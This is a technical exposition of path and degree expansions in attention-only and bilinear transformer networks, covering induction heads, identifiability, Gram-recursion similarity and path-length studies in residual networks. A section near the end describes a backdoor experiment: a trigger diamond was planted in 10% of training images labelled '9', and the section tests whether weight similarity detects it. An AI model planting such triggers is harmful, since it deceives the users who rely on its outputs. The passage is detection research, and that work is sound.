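In the example with the numbers 3, 2 and 4, the third stream ends at 4 in step 2, at 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 in step 3, and at 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 in step 4. The increase of 3 from step 3 to step 4 is the virtual head's contribution. In a real model, we compare the losses, and each drop in loss measures what the newly admitted chains add.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested in 2021, nearly all of the loss reduction came from the direct path and the single heads. Adding the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly further. After dividing the single heads by layer, the researchers concluded that the second-layer heads most deserved study.

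This result comes from one small model, and Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter much more in larger models. The loss is also not a sum over paths, so the drop in loss from adding the virtual heads last may differ from the drop from adding them first, when there would be more left to predict.

The same procedure works on a residual bilinear stack, which has no attention patterns to save, but it sorts paths by depth instead of degree. For the two-layer bilinear example with input (3, 1), the successive outputs are (3, 1), (24, 12) and (104, 216). The last step adds (80, 204), the sum of the cubic term (16, 44) and the quartic term (64, 160). Rerunning the network cannot separate these two terms, because both of the second layer's inputs receive the first layer's output at the same time.

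### What the fixed patterns hide

A second-layer head computes its scores from streams that the first layer has already changed. Both xᵢ and xⱼ in xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ are then sums of 1 + H pieces, one from the embedding and one from each first-layer head. Since the score is linear in each of them, it splits into (1 + H)² terms, just as the output of a bilinear layer does. Elhage and colleagues write out this second expansion too. The output of a first-layer head can affect a second-layer head in three ways:

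- Q-composition changes xᵢ in the score, the query side, and so changes what the head matches against.
- K-composition changes xⱼ in the score, the key side, and so changes what earlier tokens offer for matching.
- V-composition changes the xⱼ that the head copies.

Only V-composition produces virtual heads. Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns, so their effects are already included in the numbers Aᵢⱼ once the patterns are fixed.

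That is a serious loss, because the most interesting mechanism in these models depends on K-composition. Suppose a text contains "Mr Bell" and later "Mr" again. A first-layer head copies information from each token to the next, so the residual stream at "Bell" contains the information that "Mr" came before it. In the second layer, the query from the new "Mr" matches this information, so a head attends to "Bell" and raises the probability that "Bell" comes next. Elhage and colleagues call this second-layer head an induction head. It can continue any sequence that occurred earlier in the text, even one that was not in the training data. They tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

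In the expansion with fixed attention patterns, an induction head is a chain through one second-layer head, and the chain does not include the first-layer head that the induction head depends on. The term-importance test therefore attributes to the second layer a loss reduction that also depends on the first. Elhage and colleagues say that their result rules out only V-composition as important in that model.

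They used the weights to find out which heads compose. For K-composition, they took the norm of the product of the second head's W_QK and the first head's W_OV, divided it by the norms of the two matrices, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the one that attends to the previous token. They later found a bug in their code that affected only this diagram. The corrected diagram shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

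Fixing the attention patterns also makes the expansion specific to one input. The matrix W_U W_OV W_E can be calculated once from the weights, but the patterns change with every input. A path through bilinear layers has no attention patterns, so its coefficients depend only on the weights.

### Sharkey's transformer with a bilinear MLP

A standard MLP layer's output for a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of its outputs for each input. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed writing a whole transformer as a sum of nonlinear chains through its heads and MLP layers, which wrongly treats the MLP layers as if they were additive. Joseph Miller pointed out the error in the comments, and the post now has a note that its mathematics was wrong.

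One way around the problem is to approximate the MLP. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) replaces the MLP in a one-layer transformer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer using features that are easier to interpret. It then multiplies out the matrices between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, and the result matches the original model only up to the transcoder's error. The largest multiplied-out weights don't always matter. For the token "IN", the largest weight on the direct path is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

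Sharkey changed the architecture instead and worked out the expansion for one attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP. Take one token and write e for its embedding and aₘ for what head m adds to its stream. The input to the MLP is e + a₁ + … + a_H, and its output D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) splits into four groups:

| Group | Input to L | Input to R | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| D((Le) ⊙ (Re)) | the token itself | the token itself | 1 |
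| Σ D((Laₘ) ⊙ (Re)) | a head | the token itself | H |
| Σ D((Le) ⊙ (Raₘ)) | the token itself | a head | H |
| ΣΣ D((Laₘ) ⊙ (Raₙ)) | a head | a head | H² |

In the earlier example, the three tokens hold the numbers 3, 2 and 4. Suppose one head copies the 2 from the second token to the third, another copies the 3 from the first token to the third, and the MLP squares its input. The third stream is then 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the four groups contribute 16, 20, 20 and 25, for a total of 81. The 25 includes the product of 2 and 3, which combines information from two different earlier tokens. With fixed attention patterns, a chain of heads can move and add such information but cannot multiply it.

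Sharkey's notation obscures this difference because it uses the same symbols, AʰAʰ′, for two different products. In the attention-only expansion, they stand for the pattern of a virtual head, which is a matrix product because one head moves information after the other. In the last group of terms here, the two heads act side by side in the MLP, so the factor multiplies individual entries of the two patterns, and the weight on a pair of earlier tokens j and k is Aʰᵢⱼ times Aʰ′ᵢₖ.

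The printed formula for the full transformer also omits the unembedding from the MLP terms. Its direct path and attention terms start with W_U and produce logits, but its MLP terms start with the MLP's output matrix, D in the notation used here, and produce a vector as long as the residual stream. The two cannot be added. With W_U in place, the logits are

W_U e + Σ W_U aₘ + W_U D[(Le) ⊙ (Re) + Σ (Laₘ) ⊙ (Re) + Σ (Le) ⊙ (Raₘ) + ΣΣ (Laₘ) ⊙ (Raₙ)]

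The expansion has (1 + H) + (1 + H)² terms, or 182 for twelve heads. The MLP contributes 169 of these. Two attention layers also give 169 chains, because both counts come from multiplying two sums of 1 + H terms. However, MLP terms that differ only in the order of their two inputs can be merged, which leaves 91 distinct MLP terms. Chains through two attention layers can't be merged this way, because swapping the heads gives a different chain.

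Deeper transformers of this kind have far more terms. When attention patterns are fixed, an attention layer with H heads turns p paths into (1 + H)p, and a bilinear MLP turns q paths into q + q². With twelve heads per layer, the second attention layer increases the 182 paths to 2,366, and the second MLP increases those to 5,600,322. The highest degree is only 4, since heads with fixed patterns do not raise the degree.

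### Bilinear attention

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make the patterns part of the polynomial by dropping softmax. In their bilinear attention, a head computes two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them:

Aᵢⱼ = (xᵢᵀMxⱼ)(xᵢᵀNxⱼ)

M and N play the role of W_QK, and each is the product of its own query and key matrices. Every weight Aᵢⱼ has degree 4 in the streams, and multiplying it by W_OV xⱼ gives degree 5. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a head can attend to nothing, unlike a softmax head. The induction heads of Elhage and colleagues, which use softmax, attend to the first token of the text when there is no match.

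The head now works like a bilinear layer with five inputs instead of two. Two of the inputs hold xᵢ, one in each score, and the other three hold xⱼ, one in each score and one in the part that the head copies. Write C(x, x, x, x, x) for the output of the layer, and suppose each layer has one head, a skip connection and no constant coordinate. The stream after the first layer is x + C₁(x, x, x, x, x). In the second layer, each of the five inputs can take either of these two pieces, which gives 2⁵ = 32 paths. The skip connection keeps the two old ones, so there are 34. In the bookkeeping variable t, they are

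t + 2t⁵ + 5t⁹ + 10t¹³ + 10t¹⁷ + 5t²¹ + t²⁵

This count treats the five inputs as distinct. The two that hold xᵢ are interchangeable once C₂ is in symmetric form, and so are the three that hold xⱼ, which leaves 14 different paths.

If the attention patterns were fixed, the same network would have four chains. The direct path and the chain through the first head each correspond to one of the 34 paths. The chain through the second head alone and the chain through both heads each correspond to 16 paths, because the second head's pattern has four inputs, each with two possible sources. These choices of source account for all of the second head's Q- and K-composition.

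An induction head would therefore have its own path. Both keys would come from the first layer and have degree 5 each. The two queries and the copied token would come directly from x and have degree 1 each, so the path would have degree 13. If only one of the two scores used the previous token, the degree would be 9. These degrees follow from the architecture alone, so training might not produce such a head. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention on a large collection of text, but did not separate its paths.

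The number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. A layer with H heads turns p paths into p + Hp⁵, so two layers of twelve heads give 4,455,529 paths. As with bilinear layers, most of the growth is at high degree. L layers with one head each have one path of degree 1, L paths of degree 5 and 5L(L − 1)/2 of degree 9, so twelve such layers have 343 paths of degree 9 or less.

### Chains and trees side by side

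| | Attention-only, patterns fixed | Bilinear layers | Bilinear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the paths add up to the exact output? | Yes, for the text that supplied the patterns | Yes, for every input | Yes, for every input |
| What one multiplies along a route | Weights and attention patterns | Weights | Weights |
| Shape of a path | Chain | Tree with two branches per layer | Tree with five branches per layer |
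| What is held fixed | All attention patterns | Nothing | Nothing |
| Effect of one more layer on p paths | (1 + H)p | p + p² | p + Hp⁵ |
| Paths in two layers (one head) | 4 | 6 | 34 |
| Paths in three layers (one head) | 8 | 42 | 45,435,458 |
| Highest degree after two layers | 1 | 4 | 25 |

Multiplying out the weights of a chain always gives one matrix from tokens to logits, however many heads the chain passes through. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model in this form to understanding a huge linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are far too many numbers to keep in mind. Multiplying out the weights of a tree with d leaves instead gives an array with d + 1 indices. With the same vocabulary, the array for a quadratic path has about 10¹⁴ entries, and each further degree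 multiplies that by 50,000.

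## How much does one path contribute, and is that well defined?

The array of weights behind a path is usually too large to read, so researchers would like a single number for how much the path matters. For a given network and input, each path contributes a definite vector. In the two-layer example, the cubic path contributes (16, 44) at the input (3, 1). A path's contribution is harder to define when researchers know only the function the network computes, or want one number for all inputs.

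### What the function determines

Rescaling the input separates the degrees, as the two-layer example showed. If f is the output of a network and f_k its degree component of degree k, then for any number s

f(sx) = s f₁(x) + s² f₂(x) + s³ f₃(x) + …

One can therefore solve for the components by running the network at enough different values of s. In the example, the output is (104, 216) at (3, 1) and (66, 126) at (−3, −1). Half the sum, (85, 171), is the part of even degree, and half the difference, (19, 45), is the part of odd degree. Two more values of s would separate all four degrees. Two polynomials that agree on a small ball of inputs have the same coefficients, so they agree in every degree component.

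A finite set of inputs isn't enough to determine how much each degree contributes. On the inputs 1 and −1, x³ equals x, so these two inputs can't distinguish a cubic term from a linear one. Some real tasks have the same problem. If every pixel of an image is 0 or 1, then x² = x for each pixel. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113. Each of the 12,769 possible inputs is a vector of 226 coordinates, two of which are 1 and the rest 0, so adding x₁² − x₁ to any output would not change any answer. Language models read tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the problem applies to them too, in principle.

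A network's weights define its function between the data points as well as at them, so its degree components are definite even if the data are not enough to confirm them. More generally, explanations of a network's behaviour on a finite set of inputs need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.

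How much each degree contributes also depends on where the input is zero. If x is always close to 10, we can write it as 10 + u, where u is small. Then x² is 100 + 20u + u², which is mostly a constant and a linear term in u. A network that takes raw pixel brightness as input can therefore look more nonlinear than one that takes brightness relative to the average image, even if both give the same answers. Subtracting the average input first usually gives a more informative split.

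### The same function with different paths

Two networks can have the same component at every degree but produce it through different paths. For example, in a residual stream with three coordinates, suppose the first layer adds x₁x₂ to the third coordinate and the second layer adds nothing. Swapping the layers gives the same function, but the quadratic term now belongs to the second layer's path. A quadratic term can move to a later layer whenever no layer on the way reads the direction the term writes to or changes the directions the term reads from.

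The term can also be split unevenly. The first layer could add 1001x₁x₂ and the second −1000x₁x₂, which makes both paths' contributions huge but leaves the function unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, discourages such large, canceling contributions, but the penalty is the same whichever of the two layers supplies the term.

Paths can even cancel completely. Suppose the stream has six coordinates, of which the first two hold x₁ and x₂ and the others start at zero. Three layers then do the following:

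1. The first layer writes x₁² to the third coordinate and x₂² to the fourth.
2. The second layer writes x₁x₂ to the fifth.
3. The third layer multiplies the third and fourth coordinates, subtracts the square of the fifth, and writes the result to the sixth.

The sixth coordinate is x₁²·x₂² − (x₁x₂)², which is zero for every input. But at (3, 1), the path B₃(B₁, B₁) contributes 9 and B₃(B₂, B₂) contributes −9. Deleting either path alone changes the output by 9, while deleting both leaves it unchanged.

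*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model computes from how it is wired, and calls depth "an implementation choice". In these terms, a degree component is part of what the network computes, while a path is part of the wiring. Two networks trained on the same task may compute the same thing even if only one has a large quadratic path in layer 3.

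### When the function does fix the paths

Both examples use carefully chosen weights. With typical weights, the function may leave much less freedom. A stack of two layers on a single number shows why. Let the first layer add ax² and the second add b times the square of what it receives. The output is

x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴

If a and b are both nonzero, the function determines every path, because dividing the last coefficient by half the third gives a, and b follows. But the function x + x² could come from either a = 1 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 1.

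*Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) studies networks in which each layer, without biases, turns x into x + (Wx)², where W is a square matrix and the square applies to each coordinate. The paper proves that, for networks of any depth and width and all weights outside a set of volume zero, the function determines every W up to the signs of its rows. Squaring removes those signs, so the function also determines every path. The theorem doesn't cover general bilinear layers, which can add several different products to each coordinate.

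Skip connections help here because they tie each coordinate of the stream to a coordinate of the input. In networks without them, you can always reorder and rescale the hidden units without changing the function the network computes. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) show in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* that for many such architectures, outside an exceptional set of weights, only finitely many choices of weights give the same function, not counting reordering and rescaling.

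*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) says that skip connections reduce identifiability, which seems to contradict this. Its example is a residual block whose weights are all zero, which makes the network effectively shallower. This is the case b = 0 above, which belongs to the exceptional set.

A trained network can come close to the exceptional set, even though that set has volume zero. For example, the networks with a = 1, b = 0.001 and a = 0.001, b = 1 have the same quadratic and cubic coefficients, and their outputs differ by less than 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1. But the first layer's own path is x² in the first network and 0.001x² in the second. So even where the function determines the paths exactly, a tiny error in measuring the function can lead us to assign a term to the wrong layer. It is safer to treat a path's size as a property of one particular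 set of weights.

### Computing the degree components

With the weights in hand, there is no need to list trees to find the degree components. Write the stream after layer l as a sum of components, with h_l^(k) for the component of degree k. Layer l receives the sum of all the h_{l−1}^(k) in both of its slots, and B_l splits over this sum into pairs. A pair of components of degrees i and j produces a term of degree i + j, and the skip connection carries the old components forward. Collecting the terms of degree k gives

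h_l^(k) = h_{l−1}^(k) + Σ_{i+j=k} B_l(h_{l−1}^(i), h_{l−1}^(j))

The recursion starts with h₀^(1) = x and all other components zero. For the two-layer example at (3, 1), it gives

| After layer | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (20, 8) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (21, 11) | (16, 44) | (64, 160) |

The last row adds up to (104, 216), as it should. Each component depends only on components of the same or lower degree, so the expansion can stop at any degree K and the components up to K will still be exact. Subtracting their sum from the normal output gives the total of all components above degree K.

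Keeping K components means carrying K vectors through the network instead of one. The matrices L, R and D each act on K vectors, which takes about as much compute as K ordinary runs. The number of elementwise products grows with K², but these take little compute. For twelve layers and K = 4, four vectors replace 1,531 paths. Fitting the output at different values of s would be impractical here because the full polynomial has degree 4,096.

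Complexity theorists call this method homogenisation. The University of Waterloo's *Lecture 4* states the general theorem that if a circuit of s additions and multiplications computes a polynomial, a circuit of size O(r²s) computes all the polynomial's components up to degree r. The notes use the same sum over pairs of degrees at a multiplication.

The recursion is also a special case of Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, which *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (2025) describes as sending the Taylor coefficients of a curve through a function. Here the curve is the straight line tx. Existing software such as JAX, a numerical computing library, can therefore compute the recursion. In that paper's convention, dividing the k-th coefficient by k! gives the degree-k component.

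### Separating paths of the same degree

The degree recursion adds B₁(x, x) and B₂(x, x) together. Switching layers off separates them. In the example at (3, 1), the output is (3, 1) with both layers off, (23, 9) with only the first on, (4, 4) with only the second on, and (104, 216) with both on. The paths that use both layers therefore contribute

(104, 216) − (23, 9) − (4, 4) + (3, 1) = (80, 204)

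and the degree recursion divides this into the cubic (16, 44) and the quartic (64, 160).

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to divide a transformer's response among routes through attention only, MLPs only, both and neither. It must first replace the later blocks with linear approximations around the current input. For a bilinear network, the subtraction is exact without this step.

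With three layers, this method no longer separates all the paths. The balanced path 2B₃(B₁, B₂) and the lopsided path 4B₃(x, B₂(x, B₁)) both have degree 4 and use all three layers, so separating them requires calculating one of them directly. A single path of degree d needs only d − 1 multiplications, but calculating every path this way doesn't scale.

### Sizes on data

A natural measure of a path's importance is the average squared length of its term over a dataset, which equals the average squared error that deleting only that path would cause in the network's output. But terms of different degree have nonzero average inner products, so their average squared lengths do not add up to that of the output.

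Suppose a single input x is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and let the size of a term be the average of its square. The cubic term x³ then has size 15, the average of x⁶. The linear function closest to x³ is 3x, because the average of x·x³ is 3 and the average of x² is 1. This function has size 9, and the remainder x³ − 3x has size 15 − 18 + 9 = 6. So 3x accounts for 9 of the cubic term's 15 units, and no linear function can account for the other 6.

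The polynomial x³ − 3x is the third Hermite polynomial. Hermite polynomials remove from each power of x whatever lower powers can reproduce under a normal distribution:

| Power | In Hermite polynomials | Average square | Part beyond lower powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | H₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x² | H₂ + 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x³ | H₃ + 3H₁ | 15 | 6 |
| x⁴ | H₄ + 6H₂ + 3 | 105 | 24 |

When inputs are normally distributed, different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, so the sizes of the terms in a Hermite expansion add up to the size of the whole output. If a network computes x³ − 3x, its cubic path has size 15 and its linear path size 9, although the whole output has size only 6. The Hermite expansion assigns all 6 to degree 3. But its terms don't correspond to separate paths, because a cubic path contributes to both H₃ and H₁. Other input distributions also need other polynomials.

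Another option is to average the inner product of each term with the whole output, then divide by the average squared length of the output. These shares always add up to 100%, though a share can be negative. The next table gives both measures for the five terms of the two-layer example, with x₁ and x₂ drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The last column gives the shares when the inputs are a tenth as large.

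| Term | Average squared length | Part beyond lower degrees | Share of output | Share for small inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | 0% | 89.4% |
| B₁(x, x) | 24 | 24 | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| B₂(x, x) | 4 | 3 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) | 120 | 64 | 18.3% | −0.4% |
| B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x)) | 480 | 320 | 76.2% | 0.1% |

With the same weights, the quartic path dominates for inputs of ordinary size and contributes almost nothing for small ones. The linear path has a 0% share in the fourth column because the cubic path points against it by just enough, on average, to cancel its contribution, but removing the linear path would still change the output. A statement such as "most of this network is quadratic" is therefore well defined only if it specifies a distribution of inputs and defines "most".

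A path can contribute a large share of the output without affecting the prediction. For example, a path in a classifier that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Sizes from weights

One can also try to measure a path's contribution without data. In a linear residual network, each path is a matrix, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, suggest measuring the path's overall importance by the norm of this matrix. For nonlinear blocks, they add up Taylor expansions around the outputs of individual earlier blocks. The analyst can choose the weight of each expansion, as long as the weights add up to 1. This leaves a remainder that need not vanish.

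Applying this method to a bilinear layer with second-order expansions would leave no remainder, but the paths' contributions would still depend on arbitrary weights. The second-order expansion of a quadratic function around any point is the function itself, so every term would be a copy of the whole layer multiplied by its weight. Splitting B by its two inputs avoids having to choose these weights. Each path is then a tensor, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

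The full tensor of a deep network is too large to build, but the Gram recursion finds inner products without it. Dooms and colleagues used layer-by-layer Gram matrices to compress their networks, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use them to compare two networks. A Gram matrix is a table of inner products. Here its entry in row k and column m is the inner product between the tensor for coordinate k of the first network and the tensor for coordinate m of the second. If the second network has the matrices L′, R′ and D′, the calculation is as follows:

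1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix.
2. Compute the four products LGL′ᵀ, RGR′ᵀ, LGR′ᵀ and RGL′ᵀ.
3. Multiply the first two elementwise, multiply the last two elementwise, and add the results. The second pair is there because swapping the inputs of a bilinear layer does not change its output.
4. Multiply by D on the left and D′ᵀ on the right. The result is the new G.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer, then add up the diagonal of the final G.

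This sum is the inner product of the two networks. Dividing it by their norms, which come from each network's inner product with itself, gives a number between −1 and 1 that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call tensor similarity.

For example, comparing the first example layer with itself gives [1 0; 0 4] in step 3 and [20 4; 4 4] in step 4. Halving the second matrix, to average over the two input orders, gives [10 2; 2 2]. Its top-left entry, 10, equals the sum of the squared entries of the first output's interaction matrix, [1 2; 2 −1]. The published recursion omits the factor ½, which cancels when dividing by the norms.

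### What the Gaussian metric adds

An inner product of two networks' weights doesn't necessarily measure how similar their outputs are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues connect weights to outputs with what they call the Gaussian metric, the average inner product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

The calculation relies on Isserlis' theorem, by which the average of a product of independent standard Gaussian variables equals the number of ways to divide the factors into pairs so that both members of every pair are the same variable. For x⁶, all 15 ways count, so the average is 15. We can also write x⁶ as x³ times x³, with one cube from each network. In 6 of the 15 ways, every pair takes one factor from each cube. In the other 9, each cube has one pair within it, called a self-contraction, and the remaining pair connects the two cubes. The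 Hermite split gives the same 6 and 9.

For two polynomials of degree n, the general formula is a sum over m, the number of self-contractions in each network. The m-th term has the coefficient

C(n, 2m)² · ((2m − 1)!!)² · (n − 2m)!

where C(n, 2m) is the number of ways to choose 2m items from n, and (2m − 1)!! is the number of ways to divide them into pairs. With n = 3, this gives 6 for m = 0 and 9 for m = 1. For single outputs of two bilinear layers, with interaction matrices Q and Q′, the whole average is

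2⟨Q, Q′⟩ + tr(Q) tr(Q′)

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term is the self-contraction.

The Gram recursion, as printed, pairs the inputs of one network only with inputs of the other, so it appears to leave out the self-contractions. The derivation of the metric does not show how they enter the recursion. For one layer, step 3 gives 2⟨Q, Q′⟩ and leaves out the traces. For the networks x₁² and x₂², the recursion gives a similarity of 0. The Gaussian metric gives 1/3, because the average of x₁²x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3.

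### Tests on trained networks

Most of the experiments in the paper use a single bilinear layer. In the backdoor test on house-number images, 10% of the training images carried the small black diamond and the label "9". The backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, and accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared many checkpoints from before and after the backdoor training. They took the average similarity within each group and subtracted the average similarity between the groups, so a larger number means the measure separates the groups better.

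| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices compared entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, tensor similarity for class 9 alone is clearly the most sensitive measure.

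A second experiment provides a check because the correct answer is known in advance. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9 one at a time. Later stages dropped 9 from the training data and then restored it. The class-9 part of the tensor was similar across all stages without 9 and nearly orthogonal to its form in the stages with 9. An extra stage of training on the same ten digits did not change this pattern, so further training alone does not explain the difference.

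Real inputs are not Gaussian, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs under nine input distributions, the standard Gaussian and eight others. They used small one-layer networks whose task was to find the second-largest of four numbers. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions but fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. That number is almost never the second-largest, so many of the weights don't affect the answer but still count towards tensor similarity.

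The largest test compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, eight heads per layer, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct phases with sharp transitions, while existing measures mostly separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A separate score for how well the model had learned common short phrases also kept changing through most of training. Unlike in the digit experiment, nobody knows the correct phases, so it is hard to say whether the sharper division is also more accurate.

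### Limits in deep networks

The Gram recursion symmetrises each layer separately instead of the whole tensor, so with two or more layers it can assign a low similarity to networks that compute the same function. The one-layer experiments avoid this problem. For example, a network that computes x₁²·x₂² and one that computes (x₁x₂)² have a similarity of 0, even though the functions are identical. Each branch of the tree squares one variable in the first network and multiplies the two variables together in the second, so swapping branches can't turn one network into the other.

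If the similarity is 1, the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. Without full symmetrisation, however, equal functions can have a similarity below 1.

The Gaussian metric would not have this problem, since it depends only on outputs. However, for a two-layer stack without skip connections, the average involves eight factors, which can be paired in 105 ways. The Gram recursion covers 8 of these pairings. It misses the other 16 pairings between the networks and all 81 that include self-contractions.

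The constant coordinate causes a different distortion. To fit a network with terms of several degrees into a single tensor of degree n, one multiplies each lower-degree term by enough copies of the constant 1. The term xᵢᵏ then has k factors xᵢ and n − k factors 1. Full symmetrisation spreads it evenly over C(n, k) positions in the tensor, with an entry of 1/C(n, k) in each. Its squared norm is therefore

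C(n, k) · (1/C(n, k))² = 1/C(n, k)

For two layers, n is 4, and x, x², x³ and x⁴ have squared norms of 1/4, 1/6, 1/4 and 1. For twelve layers, n is 4,096, and the squared norm is 1/8,386,560 for x² but 1 for x⁴⁰⁹⁶. Adding a layer that does nothing doubles n, which changes all of these squared norms even though the function stays the same.

Symmetrising layer by layer also makes the weights depend on the path. In a two-layer network, a term x₁² from the first layer has a squared norm of 1/2, and the same term from the second layer has 1/4. Their inner product is 0 because they occupy different positions in the tensor. Moving a quadratic term to a later layer therefore looks like replacing it with an unrelated term, even if the function is unchanged.

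Calculating norms separately for each degree avoids the padding, but the Gram recursion still overstates the size of some paths. For the quartic path of the two-layer example, it gives a squared norm of 16, which full symmetrisation reduces to 13⅓. The difference comes from weights that cancel whenever all the leaves hold the same x.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that comparing individual paths could reveal mechanisms beyond induction heads. Their recursion alone would not be enough for this, because it matches trees branch by branch and has no direct way to compare trees of different shapes. For example, x²·x² and x·(x·x²) both equal x⁴ when x is a single number, but the first tree is balanced and the second is lopsided.

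A simple alternative is to run the degree recursion or individual paths on random Gaussian inputs and average the inner products of the results. This gives the Gaussian metric for trees of any shape, including the self-contractions. However, rare large inputs dominate the averages at high degree. Even for x⁴ with a single Gaussian input x, estimating the average square to within about 10% takes roughly 18,000 samples.

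## Which paths carry most of the function in trained networks?

The closest published evidence comes from a bilinear network without skip connections. Dooms and colleagues trained it to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and their analysis suggests that most of what it computes is quadratic.

### A network that is close to quadratic

The network has three bilinear layers between a linear embedding of the image and a linear map to the ten digit classes. Each layer also receives a constant coordinate. Three such layers can produce terms up to degree 8, but interactions with the constant, which are linear, make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. These two layers therefore mostly compute weighted sums of their inputs. The third layer does most of the multiplying of inputs with each other, so the network computes a mostly quadratic function.

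To see this structure, Dooms and colleagues had to rewrite the network so that the directions entering each layer are sorted by their importance to the whole network. They then calculated the effective dimension of each layer's input, which counts the directions but gives small ones less weight. They consider a layer fully linear if this value is below 2. The three layers scored 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3. When each layer was analysed on its own, the scores were 83.4, 165.9 and 100.5, and the near-linearity was not visible.

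For each digit, they also traced the third layer's main eigenvector back to the pixels, treating the first two layers as linear. The resulting images look like typical digits, so the linear approximation keeps at least some of what matters.

Accuracy at different depths tells a similar story:

| Layers | Highest degree of the bilinear network | Bilinear accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
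| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches only 23%, probably because some house numbers are light on a dark background and others are dark on a light one. A linear score that rises for one kind falls for the other, while a quadratic term such as (v·x)² is the same for both. Degree 2 adds about 61 percentage points. Three further layers add 2.7 points in the bilinear networks and 2.3 in the ReLU networks. Extra layers also add parameters, so even the 2.7-point gain may not come from higher-degree terms.

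However, the four bilinear networks were trained separately. The one-layer result shows how well a quadratic function can do on this task, but not how well the quadratic part of the three-layer network would do by itself.

The norm of the weights is also a poor guide to how large each term is on data. For example, the function 4x + x² has the interaction matrix [0 2; 2 1] on the input (1, x). Interactions with the constant, which produce the linear term, account for 8/9 (89%) of the squared norm. The linear term is four times as large as the quadratic term at x = 1, but at x = 10 the linear term is 40 and the quadratic term is 100.

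Small nonlinearities can also build up across layers. For example, applying x + ¼x² twice and squaring the result gives 2.69 for the input 1. The quadratic term contributes 1, the cubic term contributes another 1, and higher degrees contribute the remaining 0.69. Each of the two layers is 89% linear by norm, yet the quadratic term makes up less than 40% of the output. This example is unfavourable because all of its terms have the same sign, but it shows that almost linear layers do not guarantee an almost quadratic network. A better test would keep only the linear parts of the first two layers and measure the resulting network's accuracy. Dooms and colleagues do not report that number.

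This network had to learn its own skip connections through the constant coordinate. Training produced nearly linear early layers even though the architecture didn't require them, which seems encouraging. But a network with built-in skip connections already has linear paths, so its layers might use more of their weights for multiplication.

### Short paths in image-recognition networks

Researchers studied which paths matter in residual networks long before they took an interest in bilinear layers. Veit and colleagues examined a 110-layer network with 54 residual modules, trained on CIFAR-10. Its path lengths follow a binomial distribution, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 modules.

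Deleting a single module from the trained residual network made no noticeable difference for most modules, though the few that reduce the image's resolution mattered somewhat more. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten modules from the residual network, which leaves about one path in a thousand, raised its error rate from about 6% to around 20%. Shuffling the order of the modules also raised the error gradually.

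They then estimated how much each path length contributes to training:

1. Run a batch of images through the whole network.
2. On the way back, send the gradient through k randomly chosen modules and through the skip connections of all the others. Measure the gradient that arrives at the input.
3. Repeat this for many random choices and for every length k.
4. Multiply the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length.

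The gradient through a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. Almost all of the total gradient, summed over all paths, came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

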